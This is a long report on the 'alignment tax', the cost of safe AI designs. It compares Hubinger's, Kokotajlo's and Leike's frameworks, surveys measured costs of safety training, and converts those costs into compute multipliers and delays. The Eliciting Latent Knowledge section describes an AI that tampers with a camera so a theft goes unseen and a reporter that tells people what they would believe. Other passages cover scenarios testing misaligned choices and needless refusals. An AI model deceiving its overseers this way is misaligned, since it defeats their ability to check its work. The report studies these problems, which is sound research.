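# Performance and training competitiveness: judging what a safe AI design costs

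## What the two criteria ask

Training competitiveness and performance competitiveness are two tests that researchers apply to proposals for building safe AI. Many of these proposals constrain how developers build a system, for instance by requiring that people be able to read its internal model of the world. Such constraints usually make the system more expensive to train or less capable once trained, and often both. The first test helps researchers judge whether anyone could still afford to build the system, and the second whether it would still do the work people want from it.

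Suppose the operator of a national electricity grid wants software to plan which power lines to take out of service for repair, and two AI systems can do the job. The first is readable because it represents the grid in terms of the lines, transformers, loads and weather that the engineers themselves talk about. An engineer who doubts one of its plans can open the forecast behind it and find, for example, the assumption that a certain line will cool overnight. This system took three times as much computing power to train as the second, and its plans waste slightly more electricity. The second system costs less and plans better on every measure the operator has, but nobody can tell what the numbers inside it stand for, so an engineer who doubts one of its plans can only test it by trying it. A safety researcher would like the operator to choose the readable system. Whether the operator does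 so, and whether any company trains such a system in the first place, depends on how large the gaps in cost and quality are.

### Hubinger's definitions

Both terms come from *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, compared the eleven proposals on four components. Two concern safety. Outer alignment is whether developers would be glad to see a system pursue the objective they train for, and inner alignment is whether training produces a system that pursues that objective. The other two are performance competitiveness and training competitiveness, which he separated because he found competitiveness by itself "a bit of a murky concept".

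Hubinger calls a training procedure training-competitive if a team or group of teams with a reasonable lead could carry it out without completely losing that lead. The lead is the time, usually measured in months, between a developer and its nearest rival. The standard is relative to that lead and fairly lenient, since a developer can use up much of its lead on safety and still meet it. But Hubinger does not say how long a reasonable lead is, so nobody can judge whether a procedure is training-competitive without first assuming a figure. A procedure that adds six months would pass for a developer a year ahead but fail for one three weeks ahead.

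Performance competitiveness is about whether the finished system, if the proposal works as intended, would serve the purposes for which people want advanced AI. Hubinger's example is filling the economic niches that people want filled by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. The answer depends on which purposes are included. The readable grid planner may be adequate for an operator who makes a dozen large decisions a week but useless to a trading firm that needs a forecast every second.

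In the grid example, the company that trains the readable system bears the training cost, and the operator who uses it bears the loss in performance. A proposal can fail if either one rejects it.

Performance and training competitiveness are worth judging separately because extra training can make up for some performance losses but not others. Training a system for longer generally improves it, so a developer who finds a safe design too weak can often train it more, and one who finds it too expensive can stop early and accept a weaker product. For many designs, then, a single figure for the overhead would be enough. But a system that only supplies explanations to human decision-makers will not steer a robot arm, even with triple the training budget.

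Hubinger explains why competitiveness matters by considering a proposal to do nothing. Doing nothing has no chance of leading directly to a catastrophe, as an unsafe proposal might, but he calls it "equally unacceptable" because it does not improve on what would have happened anyway. As he said in the Future of Life Institute interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020), "You need your AI to actually do something." A safe system might show other developers how to build one or help researchers align later systems. It might also give its owners what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that they could make sure later systems were safe.

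Strictly, this argument is about doing nothing, but it extends easily to a safe design that nobody uses. If every grid operator chooses the opaque planner, the readable one has no effect on how any grid runs, however safe it is, and the outcome is the same as if it had never been designed. An unused design does no damage of its own, though, while an unsafe one may do a great deal, so the two are not equally harmful even if both fail as proposals. A design also doesn't need to win the whole market to avoid this objection. If a single laboratory uses it to check the plans of other systems, or other developers learn from it how to build readable models, it does some of what Hubinger has in mind.

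### The alignment tax

Researchers more often call these costs the alignment tax, or safety tax. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers in the field publish and debate their work, defines the tax as the extra cost of making sure that a system is aligned, compared with the cost of an unaligned one. An aligned system is, roughly, one that tries to do what its developers or users want. The entry counts extra developer time, extra computing power and lost performance as part of the tax, as well as money.

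Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, popularised the phrase in a 2019 talk, where he credited it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky's earlier version of the idea, in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), dealt only with time. He compared a project careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success with one that cuts every possible corner, where both have the same ideas and similar computing power. According to the Alignment Forum copy of the page, he claimed that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. The careful project would then need at least eighteen months if the careless one needs one year, and at least twelve years if it needs ten.

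Yudkowsky lists transparency among the causes of delay. A careful project has to build extra parts for monitoring, and in many places it cannot simply use an enormous neural network, because nobody could see what that part of the system was doing. He supports the 50% figure mostly by analogy with space probes that nobody can repair after launch and NASA software that cost a hundred times the usual amount per line and had almost no bugs. These analogies make it plausible that strong safety demands slow a project down, but they do little to establish the size of the delay for AI. Yudkowsky offers the figure as a normal working premise, not as a measurement.

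The Alignment Forum's entry describes the two extremes of the tax. With no tax, aligning the system loses no performance, so there is no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system loses all of its performance, so people must either deploy something unaligned or go without AI's benefits. According to the entry, the real tax is probably somewhere in between. Both extremes are described only in terms of performance, but the entry defines the tax to include time and computing power. A readable grid planner that arrived two years after the opaque one but otherwise matched it would lose no performance and still have a high tax.

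According to the same entry, Christiano distinguishes two responses to the tax. One is to pay it, which means that companies, governments or whoever else is in charge accept the extra burden and hold a system back until it is aligned. The other is to reduce it, either by improving the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align until they catch up with the rest, or by looking for aligned versions of the best-performing algorithms that add little tax. For the grid planner, the first way of reducing the tax would mean improving readable forecasting methods until they rival the opaque ones, and the second would mean finding a way to make the opaque forecaster readable. Paying and reducing are complementary, since a smaller tax calls for less willingness to pay. The aim of reduction is therefore a tax that developers would be willing to pay, and that level depends on the developers.

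### Two other ways to divide the cost

Shortly before Hubinger published his split, Kokotajlo (2020) proposed dividing competitiveness into performance, cost and date in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as competing systems do. It is cost-competitive to the extent that it is cheaper to build or operate than they are, and date-competitive to the extent that developers can create it sooner than its competitors, or not much later.

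The separate heading for dates distinguishes delay from expense, which Hubinger's talk of a "lead" does not. A rich developer might triple its spending on computers and lose no time, while a cheap method that needs two more years of research could use up its whole lead. Daniel Kokotajlo wanted the distinction because different strengths matter in different futures. In one of his scenarios, a single AI project reaches the point where its system improves very rapidly and gives its owners a decisive advantage. A rival system that is twice as capable at half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, then loses. In another, AI spreads through the economy over several decades, and dates hardly matter compared with price and quality. In a third, a few powerful factions compete with each other for almost a decade, and each wants the most capable adviser it can get at nearly any price. He offers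 these as illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that judging a safe design depends on what kind of competition one expects it to enter.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, separates performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning a model, including researchers' time, computing power and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between finishing a model's main training run and having a version aligned well enough to release. Leike put this delay at about nine months for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and estimated that by 2022 his team could do similar work in three months because it could reuse code and data.

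Leike treats performance more exactly than the other two. If an unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned version scores less, the aligned version has a performance tax on that capability. To put the gap in money terms, he asks how much more computing power the aligned model needs per use to reach Z. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. (For a model that needs four tries on a tenth of its tasks, Leike gives 40%, but only three of the four tries are extra, so by his definition the tax is 30%.) The tax can also be negative, so "no tax" is not really the lower limit. Leike reports that alignment training sometimes raised scores on standard tests, and that people on average preferred the answers of a small OpenAI model trained to follow instructions to those of the original GPT-3, which was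 more than a hundred times larger.

The three schemes mostly match, as the table shows. They differ in how they treat the resources needed to use a finished system, as opposed to building it.

| What the safe design costs | Hubinger | Kokotajlo | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, computing power and staff to build it | Training competitiveness | Cost | Development tax |
| Delay before it is ready | Training competitiveness, through the lost lead | Date | Time-to-deployment tax |
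| Work that the finished system does worse or not at all | Performance competitiveness | Performance | Performance tax |
| Extra expense each time someone uses it | No place in the definitions; in practice, performance competitiveness | Cost | Performance tax |

Hubinger's definitions do not mention running costs, but he counts them under performance competitiveness when he assesses a proposal that leaves every decision to a person. Hiring people for masses of small decisions, he says, would be too expensive. Kokotajlo puts the expense of both building and operating a system under cost. Leike converts lost performance into running costs, and so treats the two as one thing. An analyst who takes the performance figure from Leike and the cost figure from Kokotajlo will count the same computing power twice. It is safer to list running costs separately as inference overhead, which is the extra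 computing power per use as a share of what the use would otherwise take ("inference" is the usual word for running a trained model). The importance of this overhead varies enormously with the job. Doubling the computing power behind each plan hardly matters to a grid operator who asks for one plan a day, but a similar increase may be decisive for a service that answers millions of questions an hour.

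### Why anyone would pay for a readable model

So far this report has treated readability only as a drawback. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a problem that gives a reason to accept that drawback. Its example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with a camera and many mechanical devices. An AI system operates the devices. It relies on a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to humans.

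Some of these sequences will be too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted footage would look perfect, but the predictor could hardly have got it right without working out that the tampering would happen. Eliciting latent knowledge is the task of training the system to report such information, which it holds internally but does not show in its output.

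A component that answers questions, which Christiano and his co-authors call a reporter, could be added and trained on cases so simple that people are sure of the right answers, but two very different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out about the room into human terms. A "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the footage would believe. In the simple cases the person is right, so the two reporters agree. In the case of the hidden tampering, the direct translator reports that the diamond has gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Training on the simple cases therefore gives no reason to expect a direct translator. If the people who supply the answers ever make mistakes, training will even favour the simulator, which reproduces them. Asking such a system whether it is being honest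 doesn't help either. In an imaginary dialogue in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a language model that calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe replies that it is being honest.

The difficulty of getting a direct translator depends on how closely the predictor's concepts resemble ours. In this literature, an ontology is the set of concepts in which a person or a machine represents the world, and an ontology mismatch occurs when two such sets do not correspond. Mild mismatches are manageable. For example, a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor might record what there is at every point in space. A translator can find the points where the diamond is and check which description they fit. Christiano and colleagues also imagine a system that forecasts society by principles that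 never refer to what individual people believe or want. They worry most about mismatches too messy to describe in such terms, and point to existing language models, in which researchers can recognise some of the internal structures but not many others. The Alignment Research Center described learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty when it announced the report in *ARC's first technical report*.

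A human-legible world model is meant to avoid the mapping. Developers would build the system's model of the world from concepts that people already have or can learn, and keep it in a form that people can inspect. To find out whether the diamond is still in the room, a person would look up the entry for its location. This would require no separate reporter, so no one would have to determine whether the reporter was a translator or a simulator. The approach works only if the entry is labeled correctly and the system relies on it for its predictions. If the grid planner displays a temperature for each line but computes its plans from something else, the display provides no protection.

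The proposal raises the question of competitiveness again. Christiano and colleagues examine two routes to a model that people can understand. (They would use it to produce better training answers for the reporter, not to run the vault, but they would have to obtain the model either way.) On the first route, AI assistants speed up ordinary science until human understanding catches up with the predictor. The objection is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than any process that people can follow. They suggest comparing a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The explaining model might well take much more computation to train. The second route, imitative generalisation, searches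 directly for the change in a person's picture of the world that would most improve the person's predictions. That might keep the computation within bounds, but the best picture it finds could discard familiar concepts such as "diamond", and then nobody could use it to answer the question that mattered.

These arguments are about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely, and the comparison with AlphaFold is an intuition unsupported by figures. The arguments therefore establish that legibility might require far more computation, not that it will. Christiano and colleagues also set a stricter standard than Hubinger does, since they count a solution as competitive only if it uses slightly more computation than training the unaligned system. A design that doubled the computation would fail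 that test but might pass Hubinger's if its developer had a comfortable lead.

The case for a legible model also depends on whether there are easier ways to get at the same knowledge. In the January and February after the report appeared, the Alignment Research Center invited proposals for eliciting latent knowledge from ordinary models. Its *ELK prize results* records 197 entries and 32 prizes, with most entries exploring approaches that the centre had already considered. Experiments have been more encouraging. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then fitted linear probes, simple statistical readouts of a network's internal activity, and found that probes on the middle layers usually recovered the correct answer even when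 the model's output was false. The researchers knew the correct answers in advance, but people would not know them in the case of the hidden tampering, so the result does not settle the problem that Christiano and his co-authors posed. If probes also worked in that case, there would be much less reason to build a legible model.

### Constrained designs

A constrained design is any AI system whose developers accept a limit on how they build it to make it safer. The human-legible world model is the main example. Hubinger's survey describes others, including "microscope AI", in which people study what a predictive model has learned and make the decisions themselves, and "STEM AI", which developers train only on science, engineering and mathematics. The tax is measured against the unconstrained baseline, which is the system the same developer would build for the same job without the limit.

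The term leaves out safety measures that developers add to an ordinary model, such as further training to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Those measures also carry an alignment tax, and nearly all of Leike's examples concern them. But his figures are a poor guide to constrained designs. A developer that adds instruction training already has a capable model, can measure the tax, and can undo the training if the tax is too high. With a legible world model, the constraint applies from the start of training, and the developer has to commit most of the money before anyone knows how capable the system will be.

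## Setting up a fair comparison with an unconstrained system

An alignment tax is a difference between two systems, so its size depends on the baseline as much as on the safe design. An assessor who can choose any baseline can get almost any answer, so it helps to make five choices openly, in a fixed order, before looking at any results.

### The choices in order

The assessor first specifies what the system has to do, how often and how quickly it has to do it, and how to score the result. For the grid planner, the job might be to produce one plan each morning for the coming week's repairs, scored by the value of the electricity the grid wastes over a year. An assessor who chooses the job after seeing the results will be tempted to pick one that the readable system happens to do well.

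The baseline should be the system the developer would otherwise build, but it is easier to use whatever is already available. Suppose the grid wastes £24 million of electricity a year under the readable planner, and the operator would accept £3 million a year of extra waste to have plans its engineers can check. (All the planner's figures are invented.) Under a general-purpose AI model that the operator already owns, the grid wastes £26 million, so the readable planner saves £2 million a year and has no tax. But its developer could have built an opaque planner for the same job, under which the grid would waste only £20 million. Against that baseline, the readable planner costs £4 million a year, which is more than the operator will accept. The opaque planner is the right baseline as long as the developer really would build it. If the market is too small to pay for one, the general-purpose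 model is a fair comparison.

Both systems should have the same budget, date and amount of tuning, the trial and error by which developers find good settings. An assessor can instead fix the performance and ask how much more computing power the readable system needs to reach it, which gives a compute multiplier. If budget and performance both vary, neither gap means much by itself. Dates matter because a readable planner finished this year may match an opaque one from two years ago, and comparing the two would hide the delay. Tuning is the hardest of these to equalise. If a team tries forty settings for its own design and one for the baseline, the result partly reflects the extra tuning.

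The assessor must also decide whether the baseline includes the safeguards it would need in use, since the operator is unlikely to run an opaque planner with no checks. Suppose the operator would pay engineers £3 million a year to test each opaque plan in a simulator, while checking the readable plans would cost only £0.5 million. The yearly cost then rises from £20 million to £23 million for the opaque planner and from £24 million to £24.5 million for the readable one. This shrinks the gap from £4 million to £1.5 million, and the operator should choose the readable planner.

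This sum should include only safeguards that the operator would pay for or that the law requires. Otherwise, a safety researcher could make any design look cheap by adding precautions to the baseline that nobody would take. The assessor could also count the same benefit twice. If the operator offered £3 million for readability partly to avoid the simulator tests, the assessor has to subtract that part once the baseline's costs include the tests. The readable planner still wins if at least £1.5 million of the offer was for benefits that the tests do not provide.

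Finally, the assessor separates one-off costs, such as training, from recurring ones, such as checking plans. Suppose the developer could close the original £4 million gap by spending another £8 million on training. Over two years, that comes to £4 million a year if one operator uses the planner, so nobody gains, but only £400,000 a year each if ten operators use it. A single total would hide this difference, because the yearly cost per operator depends on how many operators use the system and for how long.

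### What safety training has cost

Researchers have measured the tax most often for safety post-training, the further training that teaches a finished language model to refuse harmful requests. This case is convenient because the same model exists before and after. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a difference in benchmark scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D)$$

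Here θ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) before and after safety training, D is a set of test questions, and Φ is the score on them. A model that scores 63% before and 56% after has a tax of seven points, and a model that improves has a negative tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use almost the same formula in *SAVeR²* but count every negative tax as zero. This hides any gains, so averaging the figures over several tests will overstate the tax.

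Early measurements suggested that the tax might disappear as models grew. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) tested a very mild intervention that involved no safety training. They put fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each question and compared scores with and without them. On two tests of Python programming, smaller models did much worse with the conversations, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, models of all sizes did slightly worse with the conversations, but changes in formatting affected scores far more.

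The following year Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used actual training, which rewarded models for the kinds of answer that people had preferred. Small models again lost accuracy on the average of seven tests. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models gained accuracy on questions without worked examples and held level on questions with them. The researchers warned in a footnote that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones.

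Later results on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, were much less reassuring. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science but gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions. Training it on 1,000 examples of immediate refusal reduced harmful answers to 0.8%, but also reduced the average score to 32.5%. Training it instead on 1,000 examples of long reasoning followed by refusal, from the SafeChain dataset, reduced the score only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the questions.

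The size of the tax in the SafeChain result also depends on the baseline. The tax is seven points compared with the reasoning model, s1.1-32B. But s1.1-32B was made from an ordinary model that averaged 40.8%, and the safety-trained version scores more than fifteen points higher than that model. The safety-trained version is also less safe than the ordinary model, which gave harmful answers only 16.7% of the time. Seven points is the right figure for a developer who would otherwise release a reasoning model.

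Some of the loss comes from how developers carry out the training. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that training on text written by another model or a person harms a model's performance. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rewrite the safety examples in its own words, then trained it on the new versions with all other settings unchanged. Before any safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four tests. Training on the original examples of immediate refusal lowered that average to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten ones lowered it only to 48.7%. The rewritten examples also gave a slightly lower average safety score, 96.3% compared with 99.5%. So more than three-quarters of the apparent safety tax came from the wording of the examples. Rewriting helped much less with a dataset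 of more carefully reasoned refusals, raising the average only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues treat part of the tax as a kind of forgetting, in which changes that make a model safer also disturb parameters that its other abilities rely on. During safety training, they use small samples of general questions to estimate which directions of change would affect performance on those questions. They then remove the part of each safety update g that lies along those directions, leaving g − U(Uᵀg), where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions. On one 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary safety training cut the score for following instructions from 64.3% to 57.3%, while the corrected training cut it only to 63.0%. With the correction, the score for resisting harmful requests rose from 44.8% to 87.4%, compared with 90.5% under ordinary training. The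 correction barely helped on a test of robustness to deceptively altered text, though, and training took 2 hours 56 minutes instead of 1 hour 49, so in Leike's terms it lowers the performance tax by raising the development tax.

The *SAVeR²* method makes a similar correction, but only where the safety update conflicts with reasoning, and trains the model on mathematics and code at the same time. Sun, Liu and colleagues report no loss of general reasoning on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. A score that matches the original model's does not prove that the tax is zero, because a developer who used the same mathematics and code training without the safety data might have got a higher score. The paper's derivation uses this stricter comparison for each training step, but its overall formula compares against the original model.

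Two other experiments from 2026 isolate the effect of safety data by training models that differ in little else. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on the same 60,000 instruction examples. They added 20,000 more ordinary instructions for one copy and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. They then asked both copies questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, and had another language model judge which answer was more helpful. The copy without safety training won 57.9% of the English comparisons, but only 41.6% on average across four other languages. Yoon, Park and Ritter think this figure was lower because the safeguards, which the model had learned in English, engaged less often in other languages, not because the same safety took away less helpfulness there.

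In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues intervened earlier, in the main training run. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of the models, synthetic documents in which AI systems face a temptation and behave well made up about 1% of the training data. All the models then had the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained without the documents chose the misaligned option in 34% of test scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained with them. The average score on seven ability tests was 49% without the documents, 45% with them, and 47% when they were added only near the end of training.

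### Why these figures say little about a legible world model

Like Leike's figures, almost all of these results come from models that were already capable. Even Tice and colleagues changed only the text their models read, not the architecture or the form of the internal representations. A constraint on the world model applies to both, so there is no earlier version of the system to supply the first score in the formula. Someone has to train a separate baseline from scratch, and any difference in data, compute or tuning then becomes part of the apparent tax. Even small-scale training takes a lot of compute. Each run in Tice and colleagues' experiment took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s, which was too much for them to repeat the runs and measure how much the scores vary by chance.

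The remedies do not carry over either, because rewriting the safety examples or correcting the updates protects abilities the model already has, whereas a legible world model might prevent an ability from forming. Larger models lost less performance from the training that Bai and his co-authors gave them, but a larger world model may hold more knowledge that fits no human concept, in which case requiring legibility would reduce performance more as size grows. Experiments on interpretable architectures are a better guide to what it takes to train a legible world model.

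### How comparisons go wrong

A weak baseline often produces a negative tax, meaning that the safer system appears to perform better than the unconstrained one. Bai and colleagues found that safety training improved their larger models, but the comparison was with raw models, which have learned only to continue a text. A company that sells an assistant would never offer customers a raw model. Its real alternative is a model trained to be helpful but not harmless, and Bai and colleagues trained some of those too. The gains over the raw models may have come entirely from the helpfulness training, in which case they don't show how harmlessness training affected performance. A negative tax can be real, but it is a good reason to ask whether anyone would have used the baseline for the job.

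A benchmark is a poor basis for comparison when it can no longer separate good systems from each other. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had this problem to a high or very high degree. A gap of a point or two with no margin of error is a warning sign, and margins are rare. In a review of 445 benchmark articles that they also cite, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Short tests are also risky because a few answers can change the score substantially. One of the three tests behind the seven-point tax on s1.1-32B was a mathematics competition with 30 questions. The model got three fewer right after the SafeChain training, and that difference accounts for nearly half of the tax.

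Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmark questions rarely trigger a model's safeguards, so the scores don't reflect the usefulness lost to needless refusals and cautious, less informative answers. Limits on length can distort scores too. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning and answer together. On one broad test of knowledge, their reasoning model scored 28.7% before any safety training, half the score of an ordinary model of similar size. It may have reached the token limit before finishing its answers. If so, safety training that made its reasoning longer or shorter would change the score without changing its knowledge.

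Unequal tuning can make the measured tax too small or too large. Researchers who tune their safe method but leave the baseline on its default settings will make the tax look too small. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the bias probably ran the other way, as they acknowledge. Other researchers had already tuned the original mix of training text on four of the seven ability tests, so adding almost anything to it might lower those scores. When the extra documents were included throughout training, the two largest losses, of eleven points each, were on tests used for tuning, while scores on the three tests not used for tuning changed by at most two points. Finding this error requires checking who chose the settings for each system and which tests they used to choose them.

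The remaining error is to report the loss in performance without the change in safety. Huang and colleagues gave the same SafeChain training to several reasoning models and tested them on graduate-level science questions. Two of them, s1.1-32B and LIMO32B, lost seven and eight points, so their losses were about equal by the benchmark formula. But harmful answers from s1.1-32B fell by half, while those from LIMO32B rose from 29.5% to 30.5%, which means LIMO32B lost eight points without becoming safer.

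## Units for stating the cost

Most of the safety-training experiments state the tax in benchmark points, but few of the people deciding on a safe design can use that unit. A developer wants to know how much more computing power the design needs and how much later it will be ready. An operator wants to know the cost of each use, and a funder wants a sum of money. An assessor can convert some of these figures into others, but each conversion assumes something about how performance depends on computing power or how fast AI is improving.

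### Benchmark points

Benchmark points are a suitable unit for a buyer whose task closely resembles the test. For other buyers, a point doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability. A 5% improvement on one benchmark may reflect a greater gain than 5% on another, as Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*.

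A formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, shows why. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Suppose α is 3 and a safety constraint lowers capability by 0.55 units, about what the best models gained in a year on this scale. If the baseline scores 50% on a test, the constrained system scores 16%. On an easy test where the baseline scores 98%, the constrained system scores 90%, and on a very hard one where the baseline scores 3%, it scores just under 1%. The same loss of capability therefore appears as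 a tax of 34, 8 or 2 points, depending on the test.

### The compute multiplier

A developer planning a training run needs to know how much extra computing power would make up for the constraint. Developers track a model's progress by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data, which usually falls along a smooth curve as they spend more compute on training. An assessor can draw one such curve for the unconstrained baseline and another for the constrained design. Suppose the baseline reaches a certain loss with compute C, and the constrained design reaches the same loss only with a larger amount, C′. The compute multiplier is k = C′/C, or equivalently the number for which

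$$L_{\text{constrained}}(kC) = L_{\text{baseline}}(C)$$

Loss curves often fit the form L(C) = E + A·C⁻ᵃ, where E is the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses. If the constrained design has the same E and exponent a, but a coefficient B larger than A, then the compute multiplier k is (B/A)^(1/a) at every scale. Because a is usually small, a small gap in loss can mean a large k. With a = 0.05, a design whose loss above E is 10% higher has a k of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7.

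The exponents may also differ, in which case k changes with scale. Suppose the baseline's exponent is 0.05 and the constrained design's is 0.045, and the curves cross at the size of a small pilot experiment. In the pilot, k would be 1, meaning no tax. At a thousand times the pilot's compute k would be 2.2, and at a million times it would be 4.6. If the constrained design has a higher E, it can never reach some of the baseline's losses, and k is undefined for those. A multiplier therefore means little without the scale at which it was measured.

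In the grid example, the readable planner took three times as much compute to train as the opaque one. Its k is more than three, though, because its plans still waste more electricity than the opaque planner's.

Davidson and colleagues use the same measure to price improvements. They studied techniques that developers apply to a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a calculator or prompting it to reason step by step. They call the value of such a technique its compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

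1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance, p.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute and given the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the "technique" is removing a safety constraint, the result is exactly k. Davidson and colleagues note that one could instead measure how much less compute the better system needs to match the worse one. The two methods give different results when k varies with scale. In the example with unequal exponents, at a million times the pilot's compute, the second method gives 4.0 instead of 4.6.

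Their calculations also convert benchmark points into a multiplier on training compute. One technique, in which a second model checks each step of a mathematical solution, raised a score by about eight points. On the same test, a model with roughly 200 times more training compute scored 20 points higher. If the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, an eight-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about eight. An assessor could convert an eight-point loss in the same way, but only for a test on which someone has measured models of different sizes.

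The estimate can depend heavily on the test. By this logarithmic method, further training on carefully cleaned scientific text was worth five times the compute on one set of mathematics problems and 1,700 times on a harder set. Davidson and colleagues found some of their estimates implausibly high, and warn that a very large figure may only mean that extra compute hardly helps on that test. A k of 1,700 for a legible world model would be doubtful for the same reason. Training the larger models poorly also inflates the figure, because it makes extra compute look less useful than it is.

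### From a multiplier to a delay

A developer who cannot afford k times the compute can wait until it becomes affordable. How long that takes depends on the growth of *effective compute*, which is the physical compute in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows g-fold a year. With the same resources as the baseline, a constrained design has only 1/k of its effective compute, so it reaches the baseline's present level after t years, where gᵗ = k. Taking logarithms gives the capability lag:

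$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

The physical part of g is fairly well known. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year, g is 5 × 3 = 15. A k of 10 then gives a lag of 2.30/2.71 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. A k of 100 gives about 20 months and a k of 1,000 about 31. Each further factor of ten adds the same ten months or so, so even a large multiplier may mean a delay that some developers could survive.

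The algorithmic part is much less certain. Ho and colleagues estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe, so they used the differences between them to estimate the contribution of compute alone. They attributed the rest of the frontier's progress to algorithms. Their central estimate is a sixfold gain each year, but the plausible range across the three families runs from no gain to fiftyfold. For only the models with the best algorithms at each date, the central estimate was ninefold. The table shows the lag in months under these figures, with physical compute growing fivefold throughout.

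| Yearly gain from algorithms | g | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 17 | 34 | 52 |
| 3× | 15 | 10 | 20 | 31 |
| 6× | 30 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 9× | 45 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| 50× | 250 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Even if an assessor knew k exactly, a multiplier of 100 could mean a delay of ten months to nearly three years. Ho and colleagues also assume that algorithms improve at the same rate at every scale, which they did not have enough data to test. If better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones, a small system such as the grid planner would catch up more slowly than the table implies.

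The table also assumes that the developer's spending keeps up with the frontier. According to Epoch, training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore get 1.49 times as much compute each year instead of five times as much. With threefold algorithmic progress, its g would be about 4.5, and a k of 10 would set it back 18 months instead of ten.

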